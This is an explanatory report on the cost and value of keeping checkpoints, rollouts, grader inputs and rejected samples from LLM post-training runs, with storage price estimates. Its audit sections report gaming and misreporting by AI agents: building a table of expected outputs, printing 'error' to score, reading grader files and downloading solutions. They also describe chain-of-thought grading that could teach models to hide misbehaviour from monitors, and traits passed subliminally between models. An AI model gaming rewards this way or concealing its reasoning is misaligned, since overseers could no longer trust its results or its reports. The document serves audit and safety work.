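# The cost and feasibility of keeping intermediate checkpoints and rejected samples in large post-training runs

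## What a post-training run produces and what is usually deleted

A large language model first learns to predict text across a very large corpus, a stage called pretraining. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns a system that continues text into one that answers questions, follows instructions and writes working code. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) divides post-training into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, which teaches it form. Preference tuning trains it towards answers that a learned judge rates higher, which teaches it taste. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned judge with a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check on the answer to a maths problem.

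In these stages, the model generates much of its own training text. It writes answers, a grader scores them, and the developer uses the scores to train the next version. By the end, the developer has the finished weights but has often deleted the intermediate versions and most of the generated text. A year later, there may be no evidence left to show when the model picked up a bad habit or whether the grader rewarded it. Whether developers could afford to keep that evidence depends on what a run produces.

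### One round, step by step

A round is one cycle in which a model generates candidate answers, a filter or reward scores them, and training on the result yields a new model. The current model first writes several answers to each prompt in a batch. Each answer is called a sample or rollout, and when the model acts as an agent, the sample is the whole trajectory, including tool calls and their results. A grader then scores every sample. The experiments in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a verifier that returned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The training algorithm adjusts the weights, and the adjusted model answers the next batch of prompts. In reinforcement learning, sampling, grading and updating happen at every step, so a round of 1,000 steps contains 1,000 batches of samples, each from a slightly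 different model.

The update itself is simple enough to write down. For a prompt x and a sample y with reward r, the contribution to the weight change is

w(x) · (r − p) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where p is the model's success rate on that prompt, w(x) is a weight that depends on the algorithm, and the last factor is the direction in which the parameters must move to make y more likely. Suppose the model answers a prompt 16 times and gets 4 right. Then p is 0.25. Each correct answer enters with a coefficient of +0.75 and each wrong one with −0.25. Four times 0.75 is 3, and so is twelve times 0.25: the wrong answers carry as much total weight in the update as the right ones. GRPO (group relative policy optimization, a widely used method) divides both sides by the spread of scores within the group, which leaves that balance as it was.

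An older form of the loop trains only on successful attempts and doesn't push the model away from failed ones. In STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, the procedure keeps the attempts that reached the right answer, and fine-tuning on those attempts produces a better model for the next pass. Sheng and colleagues describe self-training methods in general as having models learn from successful responses they sampled themselves.

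In either form, each model generates training data for its successor. An odd turn of phrase, or a trick that satisfies the grader without solving the task, can pass the filter in one round and become a training example in the next. Tracing a behaviour back through several rounds requires records from every one of them. If one round's records are missing, the behaviour can't be traced past that point.

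### The records

| Record | What it holds | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Weights snapshot | The model's parameters at one step | Running the model as it then was |
| Full training state | Weights, optimizer moments, scheduler position, random-number state, data position | Resuming training exactly |
| Prompts | The tasks, any reference answers, and the order in which the trainer drew them | Asking an older or newer model the same things |
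| Samples | Each response or trajectory in full, with the step of the model that wrote it | Reading what the model did during training |
| Grader records | The score, the grader's version and inputs, any written reason | Checking what the training rewarded |
| Filter decisions | Which samples the filter dropped, and under which rule | Measuring what the filter missed or wrongly removed |
| Code and configuration | Training code, settings, reward functions, library versions | Interpreting or re-running everything else |

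"Checkpoint" can mean any saved state of a run, so the term covers both of the top two rows. A weights snapshot is enough to run the model, but resuming training exactly also requires other saved state, above all the optimizer moments, which are running averages of past gradients kept for every parameter. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel*, the manual for one of the company's training libraries, uses "checkpoint" for the complete state, and the library writes separate files for the weights, the optimizer, the data loader, the random-number generators and the step scheduler. OpenRLHF, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, lets developers omit the resumable state to save disk space. According to OpenRLHF's *Checkpointing*, training progress is then no longer recoverable, though the exported models remain usable.

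Even a full training state usually omits the samples. The company Prime Intellect publishes open reinforcement-learning software that splits the work between a trainer and an orchestrator, which manages sample generation. According to the company, the trainer's checkpoint holds the model, the optimizer and scheduler state, and a progress record, while the orchestrator's holds counts of steps, tokens, samples and problems. Neither includes the text of the samples.

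Each sample also needs a label identifying the model version that generated it. Many trainers generate samples while updating the model, so some samples come from weights a few steps older than the ones they are used to update. For some of their experiments, Sheng and colleagues also recorded the probability the model had assigned to each token it generated. These probabilities are easy to record during generation, but recomputing them later requires the weights that generated the sample.

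Grader records can easily omit the grader's version or the components of a score. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* includes a setting that points the trainer at a reward model's web address, and a saved configuration then records the address but not which version of the model was answering there. *Grouped Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) guide to its own trainer, shows why storing only a total score is a problem. GRPO rescales scores within each group, so scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 produce the same update as scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the 10 stands for a correct solution and the 1 for a wrong answer in the right format, training reinforces both equally. Ai2 saw the length of responses to unsolved problems fluctuate when it rewarded format directly. Identifying the cause would require a log of the raw score and its components, because the rescaled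 values alone would hide it.

### Four kinds of rejected sample

"Rejected sample" can mean a sample that a filter discarded, one that received a low reward, or one that lost a comparison with another answer. Only some of these samples changed the model.

In a STaR-style round, the filter removes failed attempts before fine-tuning, so the new model learns nothing from them directly. These rejected samples are still the best evidence about the filter, because the accepted samples alone don't show how many good answers it rejected or what the old model was doing in the attempts that failed.

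Low-reward samples in reinforcement learning, by contrast, stay in the batch, and the update makes the model less likely to produce them, as happened with the twelve wrong answers in the example above. Their effect on the model remains even if their text is deleted afterward, so an archive of only the successful samples omits a large part of the data that shaped the model.

Some trainers also discard uniform groups, in which every sample for a prompt earned the same score. GRPO computes each sample's advantage (a signed number that sets the direction and strength of its push on the model) as its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. When all scores match, the numerator is zero and so is the gradient. Ai2's faster trainer drops these groups before the update, and Ai2 tracks the share of samples that still carry a gradient, because batches shrink as training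 goes on. OpenRLHF has a dynamic filtering option for the same purpose. Dropping these groups is a sensible way to save computation, but it removes both prompts that the model always fails and prompts on which it always gets full marks. If the full marks come from a grader exploit that the model has learned to use every time, the clearest examples of the exploit are in the discarded groups.

Each entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected, or dispreferred, answer. The developer uses both answers to fit a reward model or to train the language model directly with a method such as DPO (direct preference optimization). Dispreferred answers are the rejected samples most likely to survive, because the trainer reads them from a dataset file that had to be saved first. If a developer samples eight candidates and keeps only the best and the worst, the other six are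 dropped before training and belong with the filtered-out samples.

### What the default settings keep

Some trainers can save checkpoints regularly and delete all but the last few, but this is rarely the default. Prime Intellect's trainer writes no checkpoints unless the user asks, which the company says is to save disk space. With basic checkpointing switched on, it writes only the final one. Fireworks AI sells reinforcement fine-tuning as a hosted service, and its *RFT parameters reference* gives a default interval of zero for full-state checkpoints. This means that none are saved during the run, although a successful run saves its final state. The current *Config Explanation* for verl, an open-source reinforcement-learning library, gives a default saving frequency of −1. OpenRLHF uses that value for "never", and verl probably does too. Once a user turns saving on, verl keeps earlier checkpoints.

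NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel keeps every intermediate checkpoint by default. Of the tools here whose defaults are clear, only Kauldron, a general training library, has a small default limit, which is three checkpoints. So intermediate states are more often missing because nobody configured the trainer to save them than because a clean-up rule deleted them.

Once someone turns on checkpoint saving, clean-up rules determine which checkpoints stay on disk. NVIDIA's library can keep a window of recent checkpoints, with two as the example value, and it protects the newest checkpoint and the one with the lowest validation loss. OpenRLHF has caps on the number of checkpoints and their total size, and deletes the oldest when a run exceeds the count. A run of 1,000 steps that saves every 50 steps writes 20 checkpoints. Under NVIDIA's window of two, it ends with two, or three if the one with the lowest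 loss is older. Engineers save checkpoints to recover from crashes, and for that they nearly always want the newest state. But these rules are poorly suited to investigating how a behaviour arose, since the step at which it first appeared is likely to lie well outside the window.

Keeping only the best checkpoints also introduces a bias. The setting in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.utils.checkpoint*, part of the company's reinforcement-learning library, ranks checkpoints by a chosen metric and keeps the top few. If the model begins to go wrong in a way that lowers the metric, the affected checkpoints are among the first deleted. If the fault raises the metric, as a successful exploit of the grader would, the setting keeps the faulty checkpoints and deletes the healthier ones needed for comparison. Keeping checkpoints at regular intervals, whatever their score, is better for later study.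 Prime Intellect has an option for this, and OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.checkpointer*, from the training code for Ai2's OLMo models, also exempts checkpoints at fixed steps and regular intervals when it selects "ephemeral" ones for removal.

Sheng and colleagues write that developers typically discard sampled rollouts after each update, so what a model learned in reinforcement learning survives only in its weights. They also show that archived rollouts can rebuild much of a run's performance, so discarding them loses something useful. Their evidence for the usual practice is a set of citations to papers that define the algorithms. Those papers show that the methods need each batch only briefly, but they do not survey what companies store. The available software is consistent with their claim, since Prime Intellect's checkpoints hold counts instead of text, and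 verl by default logs none of the answers that a model writes during validation.

These default settings come from open tools and one commercial service. They show what happens when nobody makes a decision about retention. They don't show what the largest developers have decided, because a company training a frontier model has its own code and storage budget and can override any default.

### The running example

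The cost of keeping these records depends on the size of the run. The figures below are assumptions for a hypothetical run, chosen for plausible scale and easy arithmetic.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Model size | 1 trillion parameters |
| Rounds | 4 |
| Reinforcement-learning steps per round | 1,000 |
| Prompts per step | 512 |
| Samples per prompt | 16 |
| Tokens per sample | 20,000 |

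A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A step here means generating answers to one batch of prompts, grading them and training on them, even if the trainer splits the batch into several smaller updates. Each step produces 8,192 samples, which is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of samples per prompt (verl uses the same formula). Over 4,000 steps, the run produces about 32.8 million samples.

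One run by Sheng and colleagues trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters for 1,000 steps, with 4,096 rollouts in its last batch. The run assumed here has twice as many samples per step and a model nearly 600 times larger. Its least certain figure is the sample length of 20,000 tokens, which could be much too high or too low for a particular mix of tasks. The June 2025 edition of verl's *Config Explanation* caps responses at 512 tokens in an example configuration for school-level maths, whereas an agent that works through a software task with tools can write far more. The size of a sample archive is proportional to sample length, while the size of a checkpoint depends only on the number of parameters and how much of the training state the developer saves with them.

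## What retained records have shown auditors

Old weights and rejected samples cost the same to store whether or not anyone uses them, so the case for keeping them depends on what people have learned from going back to them. The public evidence is thin, and most of it comes from companies describing their own mistakes. The rest comes from one training team's account of its audits and one engineer's second look at old runs. In these accounts, which records were useful depended on the question being investigated.

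| Audit question | Record that answers it | What is left without it |
|---|---|---|
| When did a behaviour appear? | Weights snapshots at regular steps | The behaviour in the finished model, with no date |
| What did training reward? | Samples with their grader records, including the grader's inputs | The reward code, with no evidence of how it behaved |
| What did a filter select for? | Rejected samples, or a random share of them | A kept set with nothing to compare it to |
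| What was the data-generating model like? | The previous round's weights | Only the text it wrote |

Retained samples can sometimes replace checkpoints. If each sample is labelled with the training step of the model that wrote it, a simple word count will show when any habit that turns up in ordinary training tasks began. For behaviour that the training prompts never elicit, an auditor needs the saved weights. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, tested a model at successive checkpoints on staged scenarios in which agents could report a danger to human overseers. In two of the three scenarios, reporting declined over training. In the third, which concerned whistleblowing, it fell midway and then recovered, so comparing only the starting and finished models would have missed the dip.

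Outsiders who want to use checkpoints to find when a behaviour emerged during training have to rely on public ones, such as those of Pythia and OLMo. Replay and formal proofs address the separate question of whether a developer actually ran the training it describes.

### Graders that could read the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought (CoT) before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating or deception. The CoT is useful for this only while training doesn't reward the model for hiding those signs. If a grader sees the CoT and penalizes signs of misbehavior, the model may learn to leave them out without changing its behavior.

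In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), OpenAI reported that its graders had accidentally seen chains of thought during the training of some recent models. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, sets out the evidence and its gaps in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood saw an early draft of OpenAI's report, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions.

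OpenAI found the problem by building a system that automatically detects this kind of exposure and applying it to previous training runs. Such a scan needs either the inputs each grader received or the code and configuration that assembled them, so an archive of only final scores would not have been enough.

The affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It is unclear whether that percentage covers all of the model's reinforcement learning or only part of it, and Redwood cautiously assumed all of it. The error also affected GPT-5.4 Instant.

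OpenAI then tested whether the exposure had done any harm. It compared a grader that was given the reasoning with one that was not, and the two agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning but had slightly different prompts. This rules out a large effect on the scores. Redwood notes that the two graders without the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time, in which case the comparison could easily miss a 1% effect.

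In a second test, OpenAI tracked the model's monitorability score, which measures how much a monitor can learn from the chain of thought. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. Comparing stages required either intermediate weights or evaluations that OpenAI had run at the time. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

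OpenAI also ran experiments to test how much grading of a model's reasoning it takes to change that reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models had. The properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially.

Redwood concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. It estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the training had taught them to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals, or something similarly worrying. Its remaining doubt concerns rare events. If the model mentioned such goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader gave only those trajectories a worse score, the model could learn to stop mentioning them while the monitorability score stayed flat. Since 1.5% of all trajectories were affected, this would involve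 15 in a million (the review prints a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake).

In the hypothetical run of 32.8 million samples, a rate of 15 in a million would give about 490 samples with such statements. A developer with the full archive could search the half-million samples that the faulty grader scored, see whether the statements became rarer over training, and check their rewards. A developer who had kept a random 1% of all samples could expect to have about five of the 490. One who had kept only high-reward samples might have none, because the grader, by construction, marked down samples with these statements.

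OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood acknowledges that the staff, or models set to look for anomalies, may have read enough trajectories to rule it out, but outsiders can't check this. Outsiders also can't work out how much training pressure a weak grader bias adds up to, because the scale of the reinforcement learning is commercially sensitive. Redwood found the post reasonable if the reader trusts OpenAI on the undefended points, but "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who suspects it of selecting its evidence. Redwood also asked for the average difference between the scores with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the spread of rewards over training. This is a modest calculation with the stored samples and the grader versions.

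### Anthropic's disclosures and the hundred samples

Anthropic had disclosed similar errors earlier. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents. In one, a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training. The Opus 4 incident seems to have happened because the company was unclear about whether it wanted to avoid the exposure at all.

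Redwood mostly criticizes Anthropic's process. It argues that Anthropic should have reworked its checks after the small error, and that someone who read 100 random examples of the exact text passed to the reward function would likely have caught the large one. It estimates that noticing the fault in Opus or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and building a reasonably reliable check a couple of person-weeks. Redwood calls this wild speculation about a company it sees from outside, but the sampling claim is easy to test. If 8% of inputs contain the fault, the chance of finding it at least once in 100 random inputs is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%. At OpenAI's rate of 1.5%, the chance is 78%. At 0.01%, it is 1%, and a reviewer would need to read about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance.

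The reviewer would have to read the grader's inputs to find the error, because a chain of thought looks normal in a sample. With an archive that held every trajectory and score but no grader inputs, the reviewer could miss it. Redwood offers a way around this, by changing only the chain of thought in random trajectories and checking whether the score changes. To do that for an old run, the developer needs the stored trajectories and the version of the grader used at the time.

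In the same post, Redwood congratulated OpenAI on apparently keeping its own training free of the problem. It cited how readily OpenAI's models described their misbehaviour in their chains of thought, and what it had heard about staff efforts to prevent the exposure. OpenAI later scanned its old runs and found the problem there, though the models' behaviour had given Redwood, an informed outside observer, no hint of it.

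It is still unclear how much harm the Anthropic errors did. Redwood credits the company for its transparency and says its risk report relies little on readable chains of thought. Redwood's Ryan guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that these accidents are not the main reason. Another possible cause is the warm-start data, the example reasoning used to train a model before reinforcement learning. Testing that would require a copy of the data.

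### Audits during a run

Zarov and colleagues audited their samples during training. Their model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters and works as a small organisation of agents that share one set of weights. It trained in 147 environments, each a family of tasks with its own grading. Every one to three days, the team took 10,000 to 100,000 sessions and extracted a record of each. The records included every tool result, reward and error, and the reason the session ended. In the hypothetical run, that many sessions would be one to twelve steps' worth of samples.

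The team looked for results that should be impossible, such as a session with two final scores, and for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. It also counted crashes and searched tool calls for reads of grader files and downloads from code-hosting sites. For the three best sessions in each environment, it rebuilt the submitted program from the edit history and examined what the program did. It confirmed every finding in the raw event logs before acting, so the condensed records alone were not enough.

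Over the run, the team merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. In 60 environments, the reference answer leaked to the model in some form. One agent, asked to write a C compiler, built a table of expected outputs and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. In an environment that called for a WebAssembly interpreter, 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly the score a program gets for printing "error" on every input. That score was 75% of the best honest result, so an archive of only the best sessions could well have missed those sessions.

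Fixes had side effects that auditors could find only in further logs. After the team removed upstream solutions from the version history in one set of software tasks, 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the repository or the solution from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

This is the best public evidence that reading samples in bulk is useful, though it has no comparison run without audits. The team read its sessions within days, so keeping samples for a few weeks would probably have supported most of the work. A longer archive helps with follow-up. If an audit uncovers an exploit in the third week, the team needs the older sessions to count how many earlier updates rewarded it.

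### Going back to old logs and checkpoints

Verma reports 22 findings from two late research programmes that analysed existing checkpoints and logs. One mapped about 14 terabytes of saved checkpoints, then the logs, and ran small measurement scripts over both. The other studied how faster methods of generating samples distort the samples. According to Verma, neither programme needed a new training run, and together they used a small fraction of the compute that new experiments would have required.

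After reinforcement learning, models solved more problems than their base versions on the first attempt but fewer when given 64 attempts, which suggests that training sharpened existing abilities and narrowed the range of solutions. Intermediate snapshots were also useful in separate experiments on number formats. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 53.3% on competition maths at step 50 and 52.5% at step 100, so the second half of the run did not improve its score on that test.

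Old records can also mislead. One set of Verma's results is in directories named after NVFP4, a number format that the hardware could not run natively. The run used another format, NF4. Verma wrote down the correction, so it is still available, but a later reader who trusted the directory names alone would credit the results to the wrong method.

The count of 22 is the author's own, from a self-published book about models that train on one or a few GPUs. The book's appendix still flags one of the main findings to be checked against the raw output. For runs that crash when the disk fills up, the book recommends limiting saved checkpoints to two and using object storage. A team that followed only the first recommendation would have little left to analyze.

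### What a filter selects for

A known trick is much easier to search for than a habit nobody has thought of. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit through several generations of models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. The check included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had happened to run into a few. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming at the time.

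ChatGPT mentioned goblins and other creatures more often with GPT-5.4. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. OpenAI therefore focused on that personality and found the likely cause in its training records. It compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained creature words with outputs on the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher. OpenAI could not have made this comparison without the outputs that lacked those words, many of which were presumably the lower-scoring ones.

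The habit had also spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI found that mentions of the words rose over training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It then searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. OpenAI says the evidence suggests a loop in which rewarded samples that contain the tic become training text for a later model, but it describes no experiment that isolates the loop. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it picked up the habit too.

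Suppose a round generates 16,000 candidate answers and a filter keeps 4,000, of which 80, or 2%, have an unwanted trait. To tell whether the filter favoured the trait, an auditor needs to know how often it appeared in the 12,000 rejected answers.

| Rejected answers with the trait | Rate among all 16,000 | Kept rate divided by overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.875% | 2.3 |
| 240 | 2% | 1.0 |
| 540 | 3.875% | 0.5 |

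If 60 of the rejected answers had the trait, the filter enriched it 2.3 times. If 240 had it, the filter had no effect on it, and if 540 had it, the filter selected against it. The kept set is the same in all three cases, so it can't show which one occurred.

The two cases need different remedies. With 60, the filter passed 57% of the answers that had the trait and 25% of the rest, so the developer should repair the filter. With 540, the filter is helping, and the problem is in the model that generated the answers. Even a filter bias that looks negligible in one round can have a large effect over several. If each new model reproduced the trait at exactly the rate in its training data, and the filter kept the same bias, the trait's share of the kept set would go from 2% in the first round to 4.5%, 9.8% and 20% in the next three, though real models won't match their data this exactly.

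A random tenth of the rejected answers would contain about six with the trait. The 95% range around a count of six puts the enrichment between 1.5 and 3.1, which is enough to establish that the filter favoured the trait, though how strongly remains uncertain. This requires the developer to have drawn the tenth at random and recorded the fraction.

Even a precisely measured enrichment may not mean that the filter responded to the trait itself, because goblins might appear more often in longer or livelier answers, which the filter should score higher anyway. Comparing answers to the same task, as OpenAI did, partly controls for this, and re-scoring an answer with only the creature removed would control for it better.

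### Traits that the text does not reveal

Counting a trait assumes that someone can recognise it in the text, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can transmit traits through seemingly unrelated data. A "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls as well. Misalignment could spread the same way. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports that the effect persists even when the numbers contain no references to the trait.

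In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) followed much the same procedure with open models. They gave the teacher a system prompt saying that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filtered out any answer containing anything except numbers and separators, and trained the student on 10,000 of the remaining answers without the teacher's prompt. They then asked the student about its favourite animal. In one set-up, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% afterwards.

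An auditor who read all 10,000 answers would find only lists of numbers. The auditor could look for the preference by questioning the teacher, which in a post-training round is usually the previous round's model, but this may require more than the model's weights. In these experiments the preference came from a system prompt, and the same model would not express it without that prompt. The archive would also need the prompts that the developer used to generate the data, including any hidden instructions.

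Researchers dispute how often this happens in real post-training. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended heavily on the training method. It appeared with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and was strongest when the add-on was medium-sized. It vanished with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. It also weakened or disappeared when the system prompt at test time differed from the one in training. They call it a fragile artefact. This is good news for developers who update every weight, but Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains. The traits studied so far have also been simple. Nature Asia reports that the researchers list this as a limitation and consider the mechanism unclear.

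Researchers also disagree about how closely related the two models have to be. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must start from the same weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differed in initial weights, training corpus, size or architecture. The answer matters a great deal to a company that trains on another company's outputs. It matters less within a single post-training run, where successive models normally descend from the same pretrained weights and so meet even the stricter condition.

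*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* notes from earlier experiments that shuffling the numbers within the answers, or paraphrasing the text, destroys the hidden signal. An archive that summarises or normalises its samples to save space could therefore erase the signal an investigator needs, so the only safe copy is the exact text or tokens.

Researchers have also found ways to look for the trait without the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies inherited traits from the change in the student's weights, using directions computed from the base model. This method needs the student's LoRA update, or snapshots from before and after training, but none of the samples. The paper also cites work that recovers a trait from the training data by searching for a prompt that explains the data. Retained data might therefore help an auditor with the right tools,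 though reading it alone won't reveal the trait.

A filter can create the same problem without any generated text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method called Logit-Linear Selection, in which the experimenter scores existing preference data by how well it agrees with a teacher prompted to hold a bias, then trains on the selected examples. The bias lies in which examples were chosen, and each one may look harmless on its own. To detect it, an auditor would want to see the examples the method rejected.

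Redwood raised a related worry in its review of the OpenAI case. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a flaw in an earlier model's reasoning could pass to later ones, where staff would find it very hard to trace.

### The review that Anthropic stopped

Anthropic reported a different result from these cases. In February 2026 it set a goal of running an oversight process over a representative sample of the post-training data and rewards behind its production models. The process would look for egregious conflicts with Claude's Constitution, the published document on how the model should behave, that Claude itself could detect. On 19 October, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reported that the review had surfaced nothing beyond what existing review processes were already catching, so the company no longer runs it routinely. A recent re-run on a sample of training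 data also flagged nothing.

The empty result is evidence against one argument for keeping everything, that regularly reading the archive will keep turning up hidden faults. The frontier developer that reported it had publicly committed to the exercise and had little to gain from reporting that it found nothing. If existing checks catch the major problems while the data are fresh, a second general reading adds cost and finds little more.

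The result supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to. Anthropic doesn't report the sample size or what its existing reviews were catching, and a clean sample only limits how common a fault can be. If a reviewer who never misses a fault reads 10,000 random samples and finds none, the true rate is probably below 0.03%. At that rate, a run of 32.8 million samples could still contain almost 10,000 bad ones.

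Anthropic's reviewers were also looking for violations of its constitution. A stray goblin is not a violation, and a sample whose chain of thought reached the wrong grader may not be one either. Anthropic's own 8% error was a technical fault that a reader looking for objectionable content could easily miss. In OpenAI's successful searches, staff knew to look for grader access or the word "goblin" and could scan old records for it. Anthropic's reviewers had no such lead, so their result tells us little about how well a targeted search would work. The re-run was possible only because Anthropic still had training data to sample.

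The value of an archive that people open only after an incident should therefore depend on how often incidents occur and how much the old records help. Nobody has published those rates. The known cases are also biased, since companies have more reason to describe an investigation that found the cause than one in which the archive didn't help. Investigation is sometimes still possible after records are deleted. For example, OpenAI could rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, though it avoided that expense for questions that stored samples could answer.

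The goblin case suggests how long such records need to last. OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, took it seriously only with GPT-5.4 some months later, and published the cause on 29 April 2026, by which time GPT-5.5 had inherited it. Deleting samples at the end of each run would have left a developer with nothing to compare, but keeping them until the next model or two had been in use for a while would have been enough. These cases offer much weaker support for keeping every sample for many years.

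## Size and price of full checkpoints

A checkpoint's size is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes stored for each. Most developers run finished models in BF16, a 16-bit format that takes 2 bytes per weight. A weights-only snapshot from the hypothetical trillion-parameter run therefore takes 2 TB. A full training state is about six times larger, because the optimizer keeps several high-precision numbers for every parameter.

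### Bytes per parameter

Most large trainers use mixed precision. The model computes with 16-bit weights, while the optimizer updates a second, 32-bit copy called the master weights. A single update is often too small to change a 16-bit number, but in 32 bits many small updates can add up until the 16-bit weight changes too. Adam, the most common optimizer, also keeps two moments for each parameter, one for its gradient and one for the squared gradient, and trainers usually store both in 32 bits as well. Each 32-bit number takes 4 bytes, so the sum is

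4 (master weight) + 4 (first moment) + 4 (second moment) = 12 bytes per parameter

The 16-bit weights need no extra space, since rounding the master weights reproduces them. The scheduler position, random-number state and data position are tiny by comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives about 840 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, using the same calculation.

Published sizes fit these figures well. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) reports 247.2 GB for the weights of Nemotron-3 Super, an open NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters. That is 3% more than 2 bytes per parameter would give, a gap that rounding in the advertised model size could explain. For full states, *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang et al., 2026) reports 106.6 GB per save for Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7.6 billion parameters. That is 14 bytes per parameter, made up of the 12 bytes above and 2 more for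 an extra BF16 copy of the weights kept for evaluation.

In a post promoting its compression library, NVIDIA puts a 70-billion-parameter checkpoint at 782 GB. That figure is in binary units and equals 840 decimal gigabytes, or 12 bytes per parameter again. The match is a coincidence, because NVIDIA counts different items: 2 bytes for BF16 weights, 8 for the two moments and 2 for gradients, with no master weights. A trainer no longer needs the gradients once it has finished an update. But a trainer that keeps master weights could not resume exactly from the items on NVIDIA's list, because it would restart from rounded values and lose the small updates that had accumulated.

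The size also depends on the optimizer. Yao and He (2026), in *FlashNext-RL*, used Muon to train a model with 125 billion main parameters. Muon keeps one moment instead of two for most parameters, and their full state took 923 GB, or between 7 and 8 bytes per parameter. With a similar optimizer, the hypothetical run's full state would be about 8 TB instead of 12 TB.

Their model also had a large lookup table and a few other parts that stayed frozen during training. Its complete BF16 weights took up 360 GB, or 2 bytes for each of its 180 billion total parameters. Each new export took up about 225 GB because the software linked to existing copies of the frozen parts instead of writing them again.

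Lossless compression reduces the size of full checkpoints only modestly. NVIDIA fine-tuned two small models for 50 steps and compressed the resulting checkpoints. Its best method shrank the BF16 weights by a factor of almost 1.5 but the 32-bit moments by only 1.06 to 1.10, for 1.18 overall. At that ratio, a 2 TB snapshot would shrink to about 1.7 TB. A state made up entirely of 32-bit numbers would probably shrink less. Storing only the weights that changed saves far more, but the sizes below assume complete, uncompressed copies.

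| Records from the hypothetical run | Weights snapshots | Full training states |
|---|---|---|
| One save | 2 TB | 12 TB |
| One save every 50 steps (80 saves) | 160 TB | 960 TB |
| Every step (4,000 saves) | 8 PB | 48 PB |

### Storage prices

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells object storage in several classes. The cheaper ones charge for reading data back or take longer to return it. AWS's *Amazon S3* price list for its European cloud defines a billed gigabyte as binary, about 7% larger than the decimal gigabyte used for checkpoint sizes here. The table converts the US list prices to decimal terabytes.

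| S3 storage class | Price per TB per month | Cheapest retrieval per TB | Typical wait | Minimum storage period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $21.42 | Free | Milliseconds | None |
| Standard-Infrequent Access | $11.64 | $9.31 | Milliseconds | 30 days |
| Glacier Instant Retrieval | $3.73 | $27.94 | Milliseconds | 90 days |
| Glacier Flexible Retrieval | $3.35 | Free | 5 to 12 hours | 90 days |
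| Glacier Deep Archive | $0.92 | $2.33 | Up to 48 hours | 180 days |

Deep Archive costs less than a twentieth as much as Standard. A two-day wait for old checkpoints is rarely a problem, since an investigation into a model's training takes weeks. At these rates, before AWS's discount for large volumes of Standard storage, a year of storage for the hypothetical run would cost the following.

| Records kept | Standard, per year | Deep Archive, per year |
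|---|---|---|
| One weights snapshot | $514 | $22 |
| One full training state | $3,085 | $133 |
| Weights every 50 steps | $41,100 | $1,770 |
| Full states every 50 steps | $247,000 | $10,600 |
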